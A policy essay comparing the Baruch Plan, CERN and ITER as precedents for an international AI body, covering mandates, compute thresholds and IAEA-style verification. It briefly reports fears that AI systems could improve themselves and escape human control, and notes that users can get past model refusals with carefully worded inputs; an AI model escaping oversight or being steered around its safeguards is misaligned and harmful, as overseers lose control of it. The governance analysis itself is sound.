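# The Baruch Plan, CERN and ITER as Models for an International AI Body

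## The three bodies and why AI policy cites them

The Baruch Plan, CERN and ITER are three attempts by governments to handle a branch of nuclear science jointly, and people who propose an international body for artificial intelligence often cite them as models. The Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under a United Nations authority. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, founded in 1954. ITER is a fusion experiment that seven members, including China, Russia and the United States, are building in southern France. Only the Baruch Plan aimed to govern a dangerous technology, and governments never adopted it. CERN and ITER run shared research facilities and have no authority over work done elsewhere.

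The Baruch Plan is the only one of the three that set out a detailed system of international control, and it was never put into practice. CERN and ITER have operating histories, but they control only their own machines.

The proposals for AI concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models by running a vast number of calculations over text, images and other data. Training and using them both require *compute*, the specialised chips and the data centres that hold them. At the end of 2026, private companies build nearly all frontier AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States lead, followed by Chinese developers.

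Some of the people asking for international rules run AI companies. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Council for safeguards in September, and that the US government rejected any new global governance structure at the same meeting. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), the fear is that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. A government acting alone has little power over developers in other countries.

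Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once headed the international chemical weapons inspectorate, cite history as reassurance that AI can be governed. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. For nuclear weapons this is partly true. A treaty and an inspection agency exist today, but both came after the most ambitious scheme, the Baruch Plan, had failed.

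### The Baruch Plan

*Fissile material* is material whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. The two kinds that matter most for weapons are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. In a bomb, the chain reaction grows uncontrolled in a tiny fraction of a second. A nuclear *reactor* holds the same reaction at a steady rate, and a power station uses the heat to make steam and generate electricity. A uranium reactor also turns some of its fuel into plutonium, which is why nobody in 1946 could fully separate peaceful work from military work. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, that a country that could build a reactor for power could build one to produce plutonium for weapons.

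The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and was the only country with atomic weapons for the next four years. In November the American, British and Canadian leaders called for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a UN commission on the subject, and the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946. The US government still had to decide what to propose there. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, gave that job to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war, supplied the expertise and the central idea.

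The consultants' work went to the Secretary of State on 17 March as the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), soon known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority (ADA) with a world monopoly on "dangerous activities", meaning work that leads directly to a bomb, such as mining uranium, making bomb material and researching explosives. States could continue peaceful work under licence from the authority.

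President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American position. Baruch kept most of the report. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change concerned enforcement, which the consultants had deliberately not addressed. He wanted fixed penalties for violators that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could block with its veto. His speech presenting this position on 14 June 1946 is known as the Baruch Plan.

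The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a proposal to ban the bomb first and arrange controls afterwards. Neither side changed its position, and when the American proposal came to a vote at the end of December, ten states voted for it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Department of Energy judges that the plan was dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the study that did most to bring the episode into AI policy, the world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

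Zaidi and Dafoe chose the case because great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and because influential people in the United States, the only country with the bomb, considered giving up its monopoly. These discussions were serious mainly before June 1946. By the middle of that year, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the US administration had lost hope in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, and Soviet motives were similar. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, so the failure by itself shows little about whether such a plan could work for AI. They think we can learn more from how the people involved formed their beliefs and made their choices, which seems right.

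### CERN

A *particle accelerator* uses electric fields to push charged particles, such as protons, close to the speed of light, and magnets to steer them. Physicists then smash the particles into a target or into each other and study what comes out. Higher energies let them probe smaller structures but generally require a bigger and more expensive machine. The practical reason for CERN was that no European country could easily pay for such machines alone after the Second World War.

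The name CERN comes from the *Conseil Européen pour la Recherche Nucléaire*, a provisional council that European governments set up in 1952. Twelve states signed a permanent convention in Paris in the summer of 1953, and the organisation officially came into being on 29 September 1954, after France and West Germany ratified the convention (CERN, *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born*). The word "nuclear" is now slightly misleading, because the laboratory mainly studies particle physics. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

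CERN has 25 member states in 2026, 24 in Europe plus Israel. CERN puts their contributions for the year at about 1.23 billion Swiss francs. The members govern through a Council in which each state has one vote. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, most decisions need only a simple majority, but in practice the Council aims for near-unanimity. CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, started up in September 2008. Physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted decades earlier. The World Wide Web also began at CERN, as a by-product.

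CERN is a success by most standards, and this has made "CERN for AI" a popular slogan. It refers to several different proposals for a publicly funded, multinational AI laboratory. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes advocates who want a laboratory with its own data centres, open to researchers from countries that lack them, to counterbalance a handful of private companies. Some of these advocates want it to study only the safety of AI systems and leave building new ones to others.

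### ITER

A *fusion reactor* would produce energy by joining light atoms, as the Sun does, whereas the reactors in today's power stations split heavy ones. The easiest fusion reaction to achieve in a laboratory combines two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, and needs a temperature of about 150 million degrees Celsius. No solid container could hold fuel that hot, so ITER uses a *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped vacuum chamber in which magnetic fields keep the hot gas off the walls. ITER's *In a Few Lines* gives the target as 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. ITER will not turn any of that power into electricity. Its members want to learn whether a fusion power plant is feasible.

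The project began in November 1985, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed it to President Reagan, his Cold War rival, at their Geneva summit. Design work started in 1988 with the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. ITER's *History* dates the final design to 2001. China and South Korea joined in 2003 and India in 2005, the year the members chose a site in southern France. They signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006, and the organisation formally came into existence in October 2007.

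ITER has been under construction since 2010. Research is scheduled to start in 2034. The first runs with deuterium and tritium are scheduled for 2039, four years later than the members planned in 2016 and 54 years after the Geneva summit. Some counts give 33 participating countries and others 34, because Switzerland rejoined in January 2026 through the European part of the project.

ITER says its members make nine-tenths of their contributions in manufactured parts instead of money. In return, each member receives all the scientific results and intellectual property, whatever its share of the cost. ITER appeals as a model for AI mainly because of its membership. Most leading AI laboratories are in the United States or China, as Chatham House points out, and neither country is a member of CERN. Both are members of ITER, along with Russia.

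| | Baruch Plan | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Keep atomic energy to peaceful uses | Basic research in particle physics | Show that large-scale fusion power is feasible |
| **Members** | None; twelve states voted on the proposal | 25 states: Israel and 24 in Europe | China, EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, US |
| **Powers** | On paper: own or manage dangerous activities, license and inspect the rest | Run its own laboratory | Build and run its own machine |
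| **Way of paying** | Baruch's speech named none | Yearly contributions scaled to national income | About nine-tenths in parts and buildings; EU 45.6% of construction, the others 9.1% each |
| **Result** | Dead letter by early 1947 | In existence since 1954 | Under construction; deuterium-tritium runs due in 2039 |

### Three jobs for an AI body

An international AI body could do any of three jobs. It could restrict dangerous work by banning it, licensing it or taking it over. It could check that states and companies follow rules they have accepted. Or it could carry out research jointly, with pooled money, machines and staff. These jobs require very different powers. A joint laboratory needs little more than a budget and a site. A body that checks compliance needs access to places whose owners may not want to let it in, and one that restricts dangerous work must be able to order a government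 or a company to stop.

Baruch wanted the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) to control dangerous activities, carry out inspections and do research. In his speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the authority own or manage every activity "potentially dangerous to world security", which would also make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to work out the owner's intentions, because the plant itself would be "an unambiguous danger signal". Baruch also held that the authority had to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it would not understand the technology well enough to detect misuse. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer's group had already argued in March that an agency that only policed others would not know enough to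 recognise new threats.

CERN and ITER are relevant only to joint research. They are good evidence that governments can share an expensive machine for decades, and ITER suggests that even rivals can. They can't show whether a government would let an outside body close one of its projects or inspect its data centres, because no member of either organisation has had to accept anything similar.

The best working example of verification is a fourth body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 and which Summerscales calls a weaker version of the ADA. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and applies *safeguards*, which are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The ADA would have owned the world's nuclear material, but the IAEA does not. Of the three cases, only the Baruch Plan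 offers a model for restricting dangerous work, and it remained a proposal.

People who call for a CERN for AI sometimes hope that a joint laboratory would also provide some control over AI. Baruch's reasoning lends some support to that hope, but only if the laboratory is ahead of everyone else. Chatham House thinks a safety-focused institute would probably not control the most capable AI systems and would depend on the companies for information about them. Such an institute could still do valuable research, but it would have difficulty noticing what the companies chose to withhold.

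## Mandate: what each body was authorised to do

The Atomic Development Authority (ADA) would have had a far wider mandate than CERN or ITER, but even its designers did not want it to run all of atomic energy. In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Oppenheimer and the other consultants wrote that a complete international monopoly would be "hard to live under". It would disrupt American industry and encourage suspicion and deceit, and it might eventually make the scheme lose support. They also wanted scientists and companies outside the authority to keep working on atomic energy, so that its staff would have someone to learn from. So they had to decide which parts of the work the authority could leave to others.

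### Dangerous and safe activities

Making an atomic bomb requires getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building a weapon from that. (Uranium-235 is the rare form, or *isotope*, of uranium that best sustains a chain reaction.) The consultants called an activity dangerous if it accomplished any one of these steps, or could do so after small changes to the plant. By this test a uranium mine is dangerous, even though its owner would still need factories and weapon designers to make a bomb. They called an activity safe if, with only light supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon.

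| Activity | Class in 1946 | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | ADA only |
| Enriching uranium in uranium-235 | Dangerous | ADA only |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | Dangerous | ADA only |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | ADA only |
| Power reactors running on denatured fuel | Safe, though less clearly so | States, under licence, with frequent ADA visits |
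| Small research reactors running on denatured fuel | Safe | States, under licence, with little inspection |
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | Anyone |

Under the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would do all the mining, own the refineries and stockpiles, and send geologists to look for new deposits. It would also take over plants like Hanford and Oak Ridge, the American wartime sites that made plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium reactors give off a lot of heat, so the authority would also become a large energy producer. The report estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel, so about half of any large atomic power industry would be an international monopoly.

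The ADA would own the fuel for safe reactors and lease it to governments. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, take advice on it, and receive a licence along with the fuel. The ADA's scientists would then visit occasionally, partly as colleagues and partly as inspectors. For power reactors, they would also check that the design left no place to insert extra uranium or thorium, which the reactor could turn into new bomb material. States and private institutions would keep everything else, including all research except research on explosives.

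The ADA was meant to keep states from building atomic bombs, but it would also have run the only lawful laboratory for research on atomic explosives. The consultants gave it this role because they expected the boundary between dangerous and safe activities to move as science advanced, possibly in both directions. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report makes reviewing that boundary a permanent duty of the authority. If someone found that another material could explode, the ADA had to be the first to know, so that it could extend its controls in time. Research would also attract good scientists, whom a body that only did inspections would struggle to hire.

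The consultants did not settle how to compensate countries for their uranium, which mines to run when the world did not need them all, or how to take back a "safe" activity from states once a discovery showed it to be dangerous. They thought all of these problems were manageable. Their optimism is hardest to share about the last one, because by then a country might depend on its reactors for electricity.

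### Denaturing and its limits

Both kinds of safe reactor depended on *denaturing*, which means mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel so that the fuel can run a reactor but cannot readily be made into a bomb. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them takes a specialised plant. A government that seized the fuel from a licensed power reactor would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, remove the added isotope and build a weapons factory. The consultants estimated that this might yield a small number of bombs and take two or three years, a delay that was a large part of what made the reactor "safe".

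The consultants acknowledged that a country could remove the denaturant with a plant much smaller than Oak Ridge or Hanford, though it would need skilled engineers. They doubted that anyone would invent a bomb that worked with denatured material and thought it would take a major scientific effort. But they could not rule it out, and they gave it as an example of why the line needed constant review.

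Zaidi and Dafoe state flatly that denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed in 1946 that it was. This is fair for plutonium, since weapon designers can use almost any mixture of its isotopes that a power reactor produces, but too strong for uranium. Most nuclear power stations today run on uranium that contains only a few per cent of uranium-235, and nobody can make a bomb from it without further enrichment. But the rest of that fuel is uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium inside the reactor, so diluting uranium-235 this way helps to produce another bomb material.

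Without reliable denaturing, power reactors and all but the smallest research reactors move from the safe category to the dangerous one. The ADA would then have had to run nearly all atomic power itself, which is close to the complete monopoly that the consultants thought nobody would tolerate. Alternatively, states could keep reactors that contain or produce bomb material, under inspection. The consultants distrusted inspection on its own, but the world ended up with roughly this arrangement under the IAEA.

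### What Baruch changed

Baruch added fixed penalties and, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, also shrank the authority's mandate. The consultants had wanted the ADA to do all mining and refining, but Baruch gave this work to private industry. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the result as more hawkish and more favourable to business, and suggest he probably wanted to keep private nuclear companies independent. He may also have wanted a plan that looked like his own work and that would harm the United States less if the Soviet Union broke the agreement.

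Baruch's speech is less definite about mining than this account suggests. He said the authority should bring the world's uranium and thorium under its "dominion", and that the exact form of control would depend on the deposit. That would allow private mines but not require them.

Even so, the change weakened the ADA's simplest danger signal, which was the existence of a mine that belonged to anyone else. Once companies could mine under supervision, inspectors would have to track the ore, and the consultants had designed their scheme to avoid relying on that kind of checking.

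### The narrow mandates of CERN and ITER

CERN's mandate is much narrower than the one the Baruch Plan proposed, since the CERN Convention allows only basic, non-military research with open results. ITER's is narrower still, because the ITER Agreement covers a single project to test fusion power for peaceful purposes.

Governments can sign such a text without giving up much except money. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and signed the CERN Convention the following year. France also joined, and tested its own bomb in 1960. Neither government had to justify its weapons programme to the other members, because the Convention did not cover it. Among the countries taking part in ITER, China, India, Russia, the United States and France (through the European Union) all have nuclear weapons. They can build a fusion machine together because the Agreement does not restrict their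 arsenals. By contrast, the ADA would have required the United States to hand over Hanford and Oak Ridge, and the Soviet Union to let foreign geologists survey its territory.

CERN's rule that results must be published probably helped as well, because a government has less reason to worry about what a rival's scientists might learn there if everyone can read the results.

Because their mandates are narrow, CERN and ITER also have no say over outside work. A CERN member may build a competing accelerator, and an ITER member may build its own fusion reactor, without asking permission. This does no harm, because a rival accelerator threatens nobody. But people who worry about advanced AI mostly worry about what other laboratories will build, and a body with CERN's mandate could do nothing about that.

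### What a "CERN for AI" would be authorised to do

According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a Geneva summit in 2017.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four possible institutions. These categories help to sort the many proposals made since. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess risks and opportunities, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, with the IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency among its models. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and give access to countries that would otherwise go without. An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers, engineers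 and computing power to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse.

Ho and colleagues use CERN and ITER as precedents only for the AI Safety Project, which fits what those organisations do. They cite the ADA as a precedent for the Collaborative, but it fits less well. The ADA could have shared nuclear fuel with some confidence because it would have owned all of it and, the consultants believed, could have denatured it first. The Collaborative would have neither advantage, and Ho and colleagues worry that it might spread dangerous systems around the world.

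Of the proposed AI bodies, the AI Safety Project has the mandate most like CERN's. It would do safety research and publish its findings, and would not compete with AI companies. Unlike CERN's physicists, who own their accelerator, the project's researchers would have to ask companies for access to the models they wanted to study. Companies may refuse, because a visitor with deep access could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues also fear that the project would draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that build the most capable systems.

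**Training frontier models.** *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the name "CERN for Frontier AI" for a joint project that trains the most capable models itself. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gives a detailed version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants companies and countries to pool their efforts in one civilian project. They would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety and agree on a plan for going further. They would develop AI well beyond human intelligence only after these steps, and would distribute *distilled* versions of it, which are smaller models that learn from a large one.

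Brundage argues that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher now each help only one developer, and perhaps not the one with the most capable system. A single project with a long lead could also slow down when it ran into a safety problem, which is hard for companies with narrow leads. Security comes first in the plan because thieves could otherwise take whatever the project built. Brundage presents this as one scenario and is not certain it is the right one.

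In practice this project would look more like the ADA than like CERN. It would hold the dangerous equipment and release a weaker product, and it could not publish everything. Brundage suggests trying out ways to divide knowledge of the algorithms among the staff, so that nobody who left could take all of it to a rival. The big difference is that the ADA would have had an exclusive legal right, whereas Brundage counts on computing power, talent and secrecy to keep the coalition ahead. Competitors could still catch up, and the extra time for safety would then disappear.

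According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), an interviewer at Davos in January asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a halt to building bigger models if every other major company agreed. He answered "I think so", and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as the field approached AI with general human abilities.

In Brussels, a "CERN for AI" usually means an industrial policy to make Europe more competitive. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank there, has published the most detailed plans. Its 2024 report, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, starts with how far Europe had fallen behind. Eight European public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, many of them old, while Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024. The proposed institution would cost tens of billions of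 euros and would support European companies and security as well as research.

*Building CERN for AI*, the follow-up from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the institution the mission of pioneering the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speeding up applications that benefit society. Its staff would do basic research, including on how to see what happens inside a model. They would also build large models, develop products for areas such as cybersecurity and power grids, and design hardware. The plan calls for economic benefits from the first day and, later, the ability to work on the world's most advanced systems.

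These aims compete for the same money and chips. The Centre for Future Generations wants to reserve at least a quarter of the resources for basic research, because quick, practical projects might otherwise use them up. CERN has never needed such a reserve, because basic research is its whole purpose. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a proposal from Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens that also aims at technological sovereignty. They want a single research centre with CERN's independence and stability, and warn against diluting the idea.

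**Shared compute and AI for science.** A more modest mandate is to provide computers and let researchers decide how to use them. The European Union has invited bids for up to seven "AI Gigafactories", very large data centres backed by up to €10 billion of public money, and the European Commission has compared its AI infrastructure plans to CERN. The Commission's scientific advisers had already proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024, according to CEPS, another Brussels think tank.

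In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) wants governments to fund frontier AI systems for academic research as well as data centres. Researchers would get basic access free and apply for time on larger systems, as they do for telescopes. Koukoulopoulos wrote after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with an internal model more capable than any it had released. Scientists outside the company could not use that model at any price. They also had reason to worry that a company's system might later reproduce unpublished ideas they typed into it. Companies also have an incentive to announce spectacular results quickly, while mathematicians need time to understand and credit them. Koukoulopoulos says that a public system could not stop private companies from pursuing scientific results. It would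 give scientists an alternative, which seems a reasonable aim for a body with no authority over anyone.

### The objection that a laboratory is a distraction

Many people who want binding limits on AI think that campaigning for a joint laboratory wastes effort, because the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They argue that the laboratory most likely to win funding, a European one trying to catch up with the leading companies, would only add another developer. A laboratory that replaced the companies' own frontier projects might reduce the danger, but only if the companies stopped and merged their work. Governments that could arrange this could probably also agree on a treaty, so the critics think campaigners should ask for one directly, with limits first and an inspection agency soon afterwards.

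Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position from the technical side in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They consider a joint global project among other options and conclude that the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. Nobody yet knows how, so bringing developers together in a joint project would not be enough.

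Supporters of a laboratory reply that rules depend on research too. Juijn and colleagues argue that making frontier AI safe is an unsolved scientific problem and that Europe cannot "bank on regulation alone". The law professor Kevin Frazier thinks an international research body has the best chance of detecting AI's risks. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* adds a political argument. It argues for a joint project among "bridge powers", countries outside the American and Chinese blocs, and lists more influence over global AI rules among the benefits for members.

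Some supporters want both a verification agency and a joint laboratory. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes an agency that would verify how countries use their computing power, alongside a CERN for AI that would train frontier models in one place. Only countries that accepted verification could import large numbers of chips, and the agency would supervise how the laboratory shared its models. Ho and colleagues suggest a related bargain, in which states would gain access to the Collaborative's technology in return for accepting stricter rules.

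The critics are right about a catch-up laboratory if its promoters present it as a way to control AI. The arguments from Frazier and from Juijn and colleagues justify more safety research, but they do not show that it has to come before limits. The combined plans are harder to dismiss, because the agency and the chip restrictions control AI while the laboratory gives countries a reason to accept both. This works only if the laboratory's systems are good enough that states would not want to lose access to them. A laboratory two or three generations behind the companies would have little to offer.

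### Can AI work be divided into dangerous and safe?

Any body that restricts dangerous AI work needs a definition of it, as the ADA did. Scher and colleagues define it mainly by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. These three tiers resemble the 1946 arrangement of monopoly, licence and freedom, except that no international authority would carry out the banned runs.

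The comparison works best for large training runs. Like uranium enrichment, frontier training needs a lot of physical equipment, in this case thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A government or agency can in principle find these chips and decide who may use them.

The right threshold is much less clear. The consultants of 1946 could start from the amount of material a bomb requires. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so they chose low limits. Their ban would begin just below the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which were already in public use when they wrote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes reporting and independent testing for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, then the largest anyone had carried out. That is ten thousand times the level at which Scher and colleagues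 would start monitoring. Both plans rest on judgements about acceptable risk, and no measurement available today could show which is right.

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on training computation. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, but some comes from methods that need fewer calculations, which let developers train more capable models without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. The 1946 plan likewise reserved research on atomic explosives for its international authority, but that was a specialised field with few other uses. A better training method can improve a translation program as much as a dangerous system. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43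 works and finds that critics of nuclear-style proposals often argue that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has uses across the whole economy. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it can reveal which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

Another difficulty is that the consultants' rule, under which a plant is dangerous if small changes would make it so, would cover a great many ordinary data centres, because a data centre that runs existing models can often train new ones. Scher and colleagues accept a similarly broad rule and would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a medium-sized company or a university department could afford. Monitoring is less intrusive than ownership, but it would still reach far into ordinary business, and the consultants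 had warned that a scheme that reached too far would lose support.

AI also lacks a safeguard as good as denaturing was supposed to be. The equivalent would be a model that is useful for ordinary work but impossible to use for harm. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Scher and colleagues point out that users can get around these safeguards fairly easily with carefully worded inputs. Removing a denaturant, by contrast, would have required an industrial plant. Brundage's distilled models might be safer simply because they are weaker, but a model that seems weak enough to be safe today may stop seeming safe once someone finds a new use for it.

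The consultants' open question about taking back a safe activity is also harder to answer for AI. A licensed power reactor would have needed more fuel from the ADA, so the authority could have cut off the supply if a discovery showed that the design was dangerous. A developer who releases a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, cannot cut off people who have already downloaded them.

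## Verification: ownership, inspection and openness

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report began as an attempt to design an inspection system that would make a ban on atomic bombs safe. It concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard as long as countries ran their own uranium mines and plutonium plants, so it proposed that the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) own them. Most current AI proposals would instead leave chips and data centres with their present owners and send inspectors to check what happens there.

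### The argument for ownership

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered a treaty that bans bombs but lets each country run reactors for heat and electricity. An inspector can see that a reactor is running and estimate how much plutonium it has produced. But a lawful reactor looks the same as the first stage of a bomb programme, so the inspector has to work out what the owner intends. Each country would also know that a rival with a similar reactor might be cheating. The report argued that a ban would encourage secret evasion under these conditions.

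The consultants' solution was to create a clear danger signal, an idea Baruch later used in his speech. If only the ADA could legally mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor, anyone else's mine or reactor would itself be a violation, as would interference with the ADA's own plants. The consultants also expected ADA ownership to weaken the motive for cheating. Rich deposits of uranium and thorium occur in fewer places than oil does, and countries would probably compete for them if they were free to.

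The argument deals well with the problem of intentions, but the ADA would still have had to find a secret mine before anyone could call it a violation. The consultants thought this was manageable because they believed geologists already knew roughly where the useful ore was, but prospectors later found uranium in many more places.

### Spreading the plants among countries

An authority that owned the world's bomb material would create a new danger, because governments could seize the authority's plants on their territory. In 1946 the important plants were all in the United States. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledges that this left other countries to either trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own.

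The consultants wanted the ADA to build similar plants in other countries and divide its stockpiles among them to create a "strategic balance". They did not expect the ADA to defend its property, since a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the host country's army. But if one government seized the plants within its borders, its rivals would have equivalent plants within theirs and need not fall behind. The ADA would also keep its stocks small and, where possible, denatured. The consultants estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war.

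This arrangement would have made the plan fairer, but it would also have put bomb-making plants in countries that had none. If the agreement collapsed, every host would have started the arms race with a working plant, and the United States would have exchanged a monopoly for equality with its rivals. The consultants said a failed plan should leave a country like the United States "relatively secure". Whether equality met that standard depended on how long the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted, which turned out to be until 1949.

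### What nuclear inspectors can measure

Governments never tried the ownership scheme, so no one knows whether it would have worked. They did try inspection without ownership, through the IAEA. Its safeguards began in a modest form around 1960 and rest on bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records how much nuclear material comes in, goes out and remains, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. At the end of each period, the operator calculates the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

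MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. It should have 600 kilograms left. If the operator measures only 560, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kilograms, and the inspectors have to decide whether somebody took it.

Nuclear material is easy to account for in some facilities. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes *item facilities*, such as most reactors, from *bulk handling facilities*, such as plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. Reactor fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In a bulk plant, the material flows through pipes and tanks as liquid or powder. Every measurement has some error, so a nonzero MUF is normal.

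The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent, expressed as a standard deviation, at plants that extract plutonium. That is 80 kilograms a year for a plant that handles 8,000. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The plant's normal error is therefore ten times the amount that inspectors most want to detect, and the missing 40 kilograms in the example could be measurement error alone.

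By standard statistics, the yearly balance can reliably detect only large thefts. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, they have to set the alarm at an apparent loss of about 132 kilograms. A thief who took 8 kilograms would then set it off about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than an honest operator. A theft would have to reach about 263 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs, to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected.

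More frequent balances help. A monthly balance at the same plant would cover about 670 kilograms, with an uncertainty of just under 7. This makes a large theft in a single month much easier to notice, but somebody who took a little every month could still hide within the error. According to CNIC's *Data*, a review of Japan's plutonium stocks by a group critical of nuclear power, small yearly discrepancies can add up to more than a significant quantity. The Japanese government answers that seals and surveillance also protect the material. This is reasonable, but it means that bookkeeping alone cannot provide assurance.

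Plants of this size have been built. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, the Barnwell plant, which the United States had built by the late 1970s, already strained the IAEA's detection goals. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process used fuel containing 800 tonnes of uranium a year. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* reports that Japan and the IAEA had no model for a plant on that scale when they began to discuss safeguards for it in 1988, and that an international forum spent four years on the problem. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) put Rokkasho's possible output at 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and warned that tens of kilograms could disappear unnoticed. Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, but its warning is consistent with the arithmetic.

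### Programmes that inspectors did not find

The worst failure of early safeguards came from undeclared work rather than measurement error. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at a research centre the IAEA had been visiting, in buildings its inspectors had no routine right to enter.

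The IAEA's member states responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. The protocol is voluntary, but a country that accepts it has to report much more, including its uranium mines and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work. Countries do not have to report basic scientific research. This exemption would be hard to copy for AI, because basic research overlaps with the development of new systems.

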